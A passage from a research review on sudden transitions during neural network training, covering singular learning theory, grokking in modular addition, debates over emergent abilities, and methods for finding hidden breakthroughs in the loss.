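Later researchers looked for settings where the trade-off between loss and complexity could explain more. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained regression transformers on a fixed set of M rules. A network can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules outside the training set, or it can memorise the M rules and work out which one fits. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training rules.

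With few rules, the networks went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, they first came close to ridge regression and then turned towards memorising, so their performance on new rules improved and later got worse. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues explain the switch from ridge regression to memorising by the free energy formula, under which the simpler solution comes first and the more accurate one replaces it as training continues. In support of this, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of rules, and it overtook that of ridge regression at around the number where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

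This is better evidence for the theory than the falling LLC in LR3 and LR4. But according to the formula, networks should always end up with the memorising solution, and with 362 or more rules they never did. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether the networks lacked capacity, needed more training or were doing something different from Bayesian learning.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. They then trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, with a smaller reward for longer routes. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in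 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest.

The network typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it took a shortest path to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly flat for long periods and dropped quickly between them, and the LLC rose at each drop. Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for the three phases were about 28, 126 and 329.

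These are transitions of the kind the 2023 proposal described, with long plateaus, quick changes and an LLC that moves in the predicted direction. They are easier to find here than elsewhere because Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most runs with two transitions. When they reduced the penalty for slow routes, the networks skipped the middle phase. They also say that the relationship between their generalised posterior and SGD is still an open question. Such plateaus could matter in practice, since a developer who stopped training in the middle phase would have an agent that goes to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

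### Sharp changes in larger models

Evidence for abrupt transitions in larger language models comes mostly from work outside SLT. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words during a steep drop in the loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and its scores on grammar tests improved soon afterwards. When they penalised this attention pattern throughout training, the grammar score after 100,000 steps was 67% instead of 74%, which suggests that the pattern contributes to the model's grammatical ability. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, although the benefit was no longer significant after longer training.

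Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report a jump during the training of Pythia-1.4B. They summarised the geometry of the model's internal representations with two numbers and marked out the region where trained models end up. At step 256 almost none of the states in Pythia's deeper layers were in that region, and at step 512 the vast majority were. No checkpoint was published between the two, so the change could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256.

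## Grokking, emergence and what training curves leave out

Even a researcher with every checkpoint of a training run could misjudge how suddenly the network changed. Test accuracy can jump even when the mechanism behind it has been forming for a long time. If the network changes in sudden steps at different times, the steps can average out into a smooth loss curve.

### A circuit that forms before the jump

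Grokking is the best-studied case of a misleading jump. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

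Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats the numbers 0 to 112 as positions around a clock face and adds the angles, so going past the top of the clock takes care of the remainder. For each candidate answer c it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

which is largest when c is correct. The network does this for five different whole numbers k and adds the results. The five waves reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

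Once they knew the mechanism, they could go back and look for it at earlier checkpoints. They calculated the loss using only the five waves, which shows how well the circuit works alone (the "restricted loss"). They also deleted the five waves and calculated the loss on the training pairs, which shows how much the network relies on the circuit there (the "excluded loss"). Training had three phases:

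- **Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400).** The training loss falls, and so does the excluded loss. The network isn't using the five waves.
- **Circuit formation (1,400–9,400).** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is gradually switching to the circuit. The training and test losses stay flat.
- **Cleanup (9,400–14,000).** The test loss suddenly drops. Weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removes the memorised answers.

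Test accuracy would date the circuit thousands of epochs too late. But the jump in accuracy does mark a real event inside the network, because during cleanup the overall size of the weights also fell sharply and the weights became concentrated on fewer waves. That event is the removal of the old solution, which is easy to mistake for the arrival of the new one, and it took 4,600 epochs, a third of all the training up to that point.

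Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measurements to predict the jump, because they needed the finished network to know which five waves to track. They also say they have no general way of predicting when it will come.

A similar curve can have a different cause. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model in which one weak input feature always gives the right label, while many noise features happen to correlate with the labels in the training set. The weights on the noise adjust quickly, which can give high training accuracy early. The weight on the real feature is a product of two numbers, so it follows much the same slow S-curve as a weak pattern in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The delay here comes from learning the useful feature late, whereas in the transformer the circuit had already formed but the memorised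 answers interfered with it. Gning and Dohmatob's model groks without weight decay, and too much weight decay stops it from generalising, but the networks of Nanda and colleagues needed weight decay or some other regularisation to grok.

### More data instead of more time

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking in modular addition becomes sharper as the system grows, as expected of a true phase transition, using the modulus p as the system's size. They trained 6,500 transformers, with 13 primes between 53 and 251, 10 shares of the possible pairs for training, from 15% to 80%, and 50 random seeds for each combination.

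Each network was scored by the ratio of the variation in its internal representations along the five strongest directions to the variation in all other directions. This ratio is high when the representations are organised around a few patterns. It rose with the share of data, and more steeply for larger p.

Steeper curves alone would be weak evidence, so the researchers made two further checks. The first used a statistic that describes how the results from the 50 seeds are distributed. If there is a common boundary, the curves of this statistic for different p should cross at the same share of data, and they crossed near 0.39. In a second experiment, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced shares, the curves crossed at 0.418 with less scatter.

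The second check was whether the peak variation between seeds keeps growing with p, as it should at a true transition, or levels off, as it would in a smooth crossover. Continued growth fitted better by 11.4 AIC points in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. AIC is a standard score for comparing models, and a gap of 10 is already large. However, Bi and colleagues tried only one levelling-off curve, and their largest prime is less than eight times the smallest.

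They left the type of transition open. For the largest primes, the seed statistic showed some sign of a first-order transition, like freezing. One would expect such a transition to split the seeds near the boundary into an organised group and a disorganised one, but they didn't split that way.

None of this shows a transition over time within one run. Bi and colleagues varied the share of data and measured the networks at the end of training, so a network on the organised side of the boundary could have become organised gradually. In this respect their result is closer to a Bayesian transition, which also happens as the amount of data grows, although they used an ordinary optimiser rather than sampling from a posterior. They also trained for at most 40,000 steps. A network that would have generalised at step 50,000 counts as one that never did, so the boundary may partly depend on how long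 they trained.

### Which solution, and when

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add modulo 53, with 100 seeds, and estimated the LLC throughout training. It rose to a peak before the networks generalised, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Training accuracy hardly changed during this period. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, yet it carried information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

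The free energy formula predicts a falling LLC here, whereas in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues a falling LLC was a problem for the theory because the loss was falling too. The memorising and generalising solutions both have a training loss near zero, so the loss terms cancel and which solution is more probable depends on the λ·log n term. Ignoring constants, the simpler solution is n^Δλ times as probable, where Δλ is the difference in LLC. With 1,000 training pairs, a difference of 1 makes it 1,000 times as probable.

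A Bayesian learner with the same training pairs would favour the generalising solution from the start, but SGD reaches the memorising solution first and takes a long time to leave it. Cullen and colleagues therefore use SLT only to identify the preferred solution, and treat when SGD reaches it as a question about optimisation.

This is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the original conjecture. If the losses are equal and the constants are small, the simpler solution has the higher posterior probability at every n, so the posterior never switches between the two. But the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires such a switch for every transition in training.

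*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the change in free energy could predict how long grokking would take. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among these the change in free energy was only weakly related to this time. A similar test on the toy model of superposition was inconclusive because the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions.

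The fall in the LLC is also better supported by measurement than by theory. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of their networks. For their main experiment, with a modulus of 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most 27,136 for a memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical solution late in training. This implies a rise in the LLC, but they measured a fall. They point out that a trained network may effectively use fewer units than it has, which would lower the second figure. It would have to use only about a third of them to bring that figure below 27,136.

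### Jumps with model size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines emergent abilities by model size, so even an ability that appeared abruptly as models got larger would not be evidence of a sudden change during training.

It may not show a sudden change with size either. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

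| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while the score for whole answers rises more than sevenfold. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

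They then rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, and the jump became a steady improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

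The same arithmetic applies to training steps as well as model size, so a jump in exact-match accuracy during training is weak evidence of a sudden internal change. Scoring can't explain grokking, however, because the test loss, which has no all-or-nothing threshold, also drops suddenly.

Some researchers defend *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also criticises Schaeffer and colleagues for counting a result as emergent only above a "notably stringent" threshold. Exact match measures something users care about, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

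A measure that changes smoothly doesn't necessarily let researchers predict when performance will jump. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was close to chance, but Wei and colleagues could not use this to predict how larger models would perform. The measures that Nanda and colleagues found for grokking have the same weakness.

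### The same size, different seeds

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: networks that could handle the longer sums and networks that mostly couldn't. A curve based on single runs can therefore jump because the run at the next size lands in the upper cluster. In a similar counting task, some seeds gave an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight one.

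As the models got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The two clusters of results remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss, so the scoring method alone did not create them. The upper cluster appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. They take this to be the minimum capacity for the task, though most runs succeeded only in considerably larger models.

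They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then continued training 80 copies on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. The two groups differed largely in whether they could answer in the required format, a less impressive ability than knowing the answers.

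These results support the idea that networks learn some skills either fully or not at all. They don't show how quickly a successful network acquires the skill, because each data point is again a network that has finished training.

### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

If many skills are all or nothing, why is the loss curve so smooth? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, one of the works that motivated the original proposal, suggest that it averages over a very large number of small jumps. They call the indivisible skills quanta. Suppose that the k-th most common skill helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), and that networks learn the most common skills first. After n skills, the loss still to be removed comes from all the rarer ones, and adding these up gives

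remaining loss ∝ n^−α.

This is a smooth power law, like those researchers observe in language models. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss by a factor of about 2.5.

To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, but the average loss fell smoothly.

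The results on real text were less clear. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens draw on several skills, but with enough skills per token their model could fit almost any curve. They say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and that it could be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends their model, suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Both versions are compatible with a smooth average loss, so researchers have to break the loss down to distinguish them.

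Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this in three steps:

1. At a series of checkpoints, they find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most strongly.
2. For each example in the data, they estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
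3. For each direction, they add up these changes over training and group the examples whose curves have a similar shape.

The first test used a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions (units, tens and so on) but not the examples where the network has to carry a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved carrying. Splitting the loss by direction raised that to 97%.

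They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained cases where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

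### How sharp is a hidden breakthrough?

Kangaslahti and colleagues place the breakthrough in a curve f at the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This compares the change just after t with the change just before it, so it finds where the curve bends upwards most. But any curve has such a point, even one that bends gently over the whole run. They call a breakthrough hidden if it comes, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off, which was at step 1,000 in the addition task. By this definition, 35.5% of their groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. This shows that their method finds later bends, but not that the bends are sharp.

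The evidence for sharpness is the plotted curves, some of which drop steeply. A better test would measure how long each drop takes, for example from 10% to 90% of the way down, and compare this with the length of the run. It would also measure how often equally steep drops appear along randomly chosen directions. Until someone does this, the result on carrying is stronger evidence that the loss contains separable skills than that the network learns them suddenly.

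If the drops do turn out to be sharp, that would bring back Hoogland and colleagues' worry that transitions could be too frequent to be useful. The behaviours that matter most for safety may be spread across much of the network and form through a huge number of tiny transitions of varying size that average out into something messy. Studying any one transition would then explain very little, and understanding a third of what produces a behaviour would not be enough for safety.

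The best reply is that there might be many transitions but that they are easy to sort. In addition problems, carrying occurs at several digit positions, and a single direction was enough to pick out a group made up mostly of carries. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues could check that group against the known rules of addition, whereas for English they had to look through examples and choose many of the final labels by hand. They have tried the method only on small models, and they say the main obstacles to using it on larger ones are the computation needed to find the directions and the need for frequent checkpoints.
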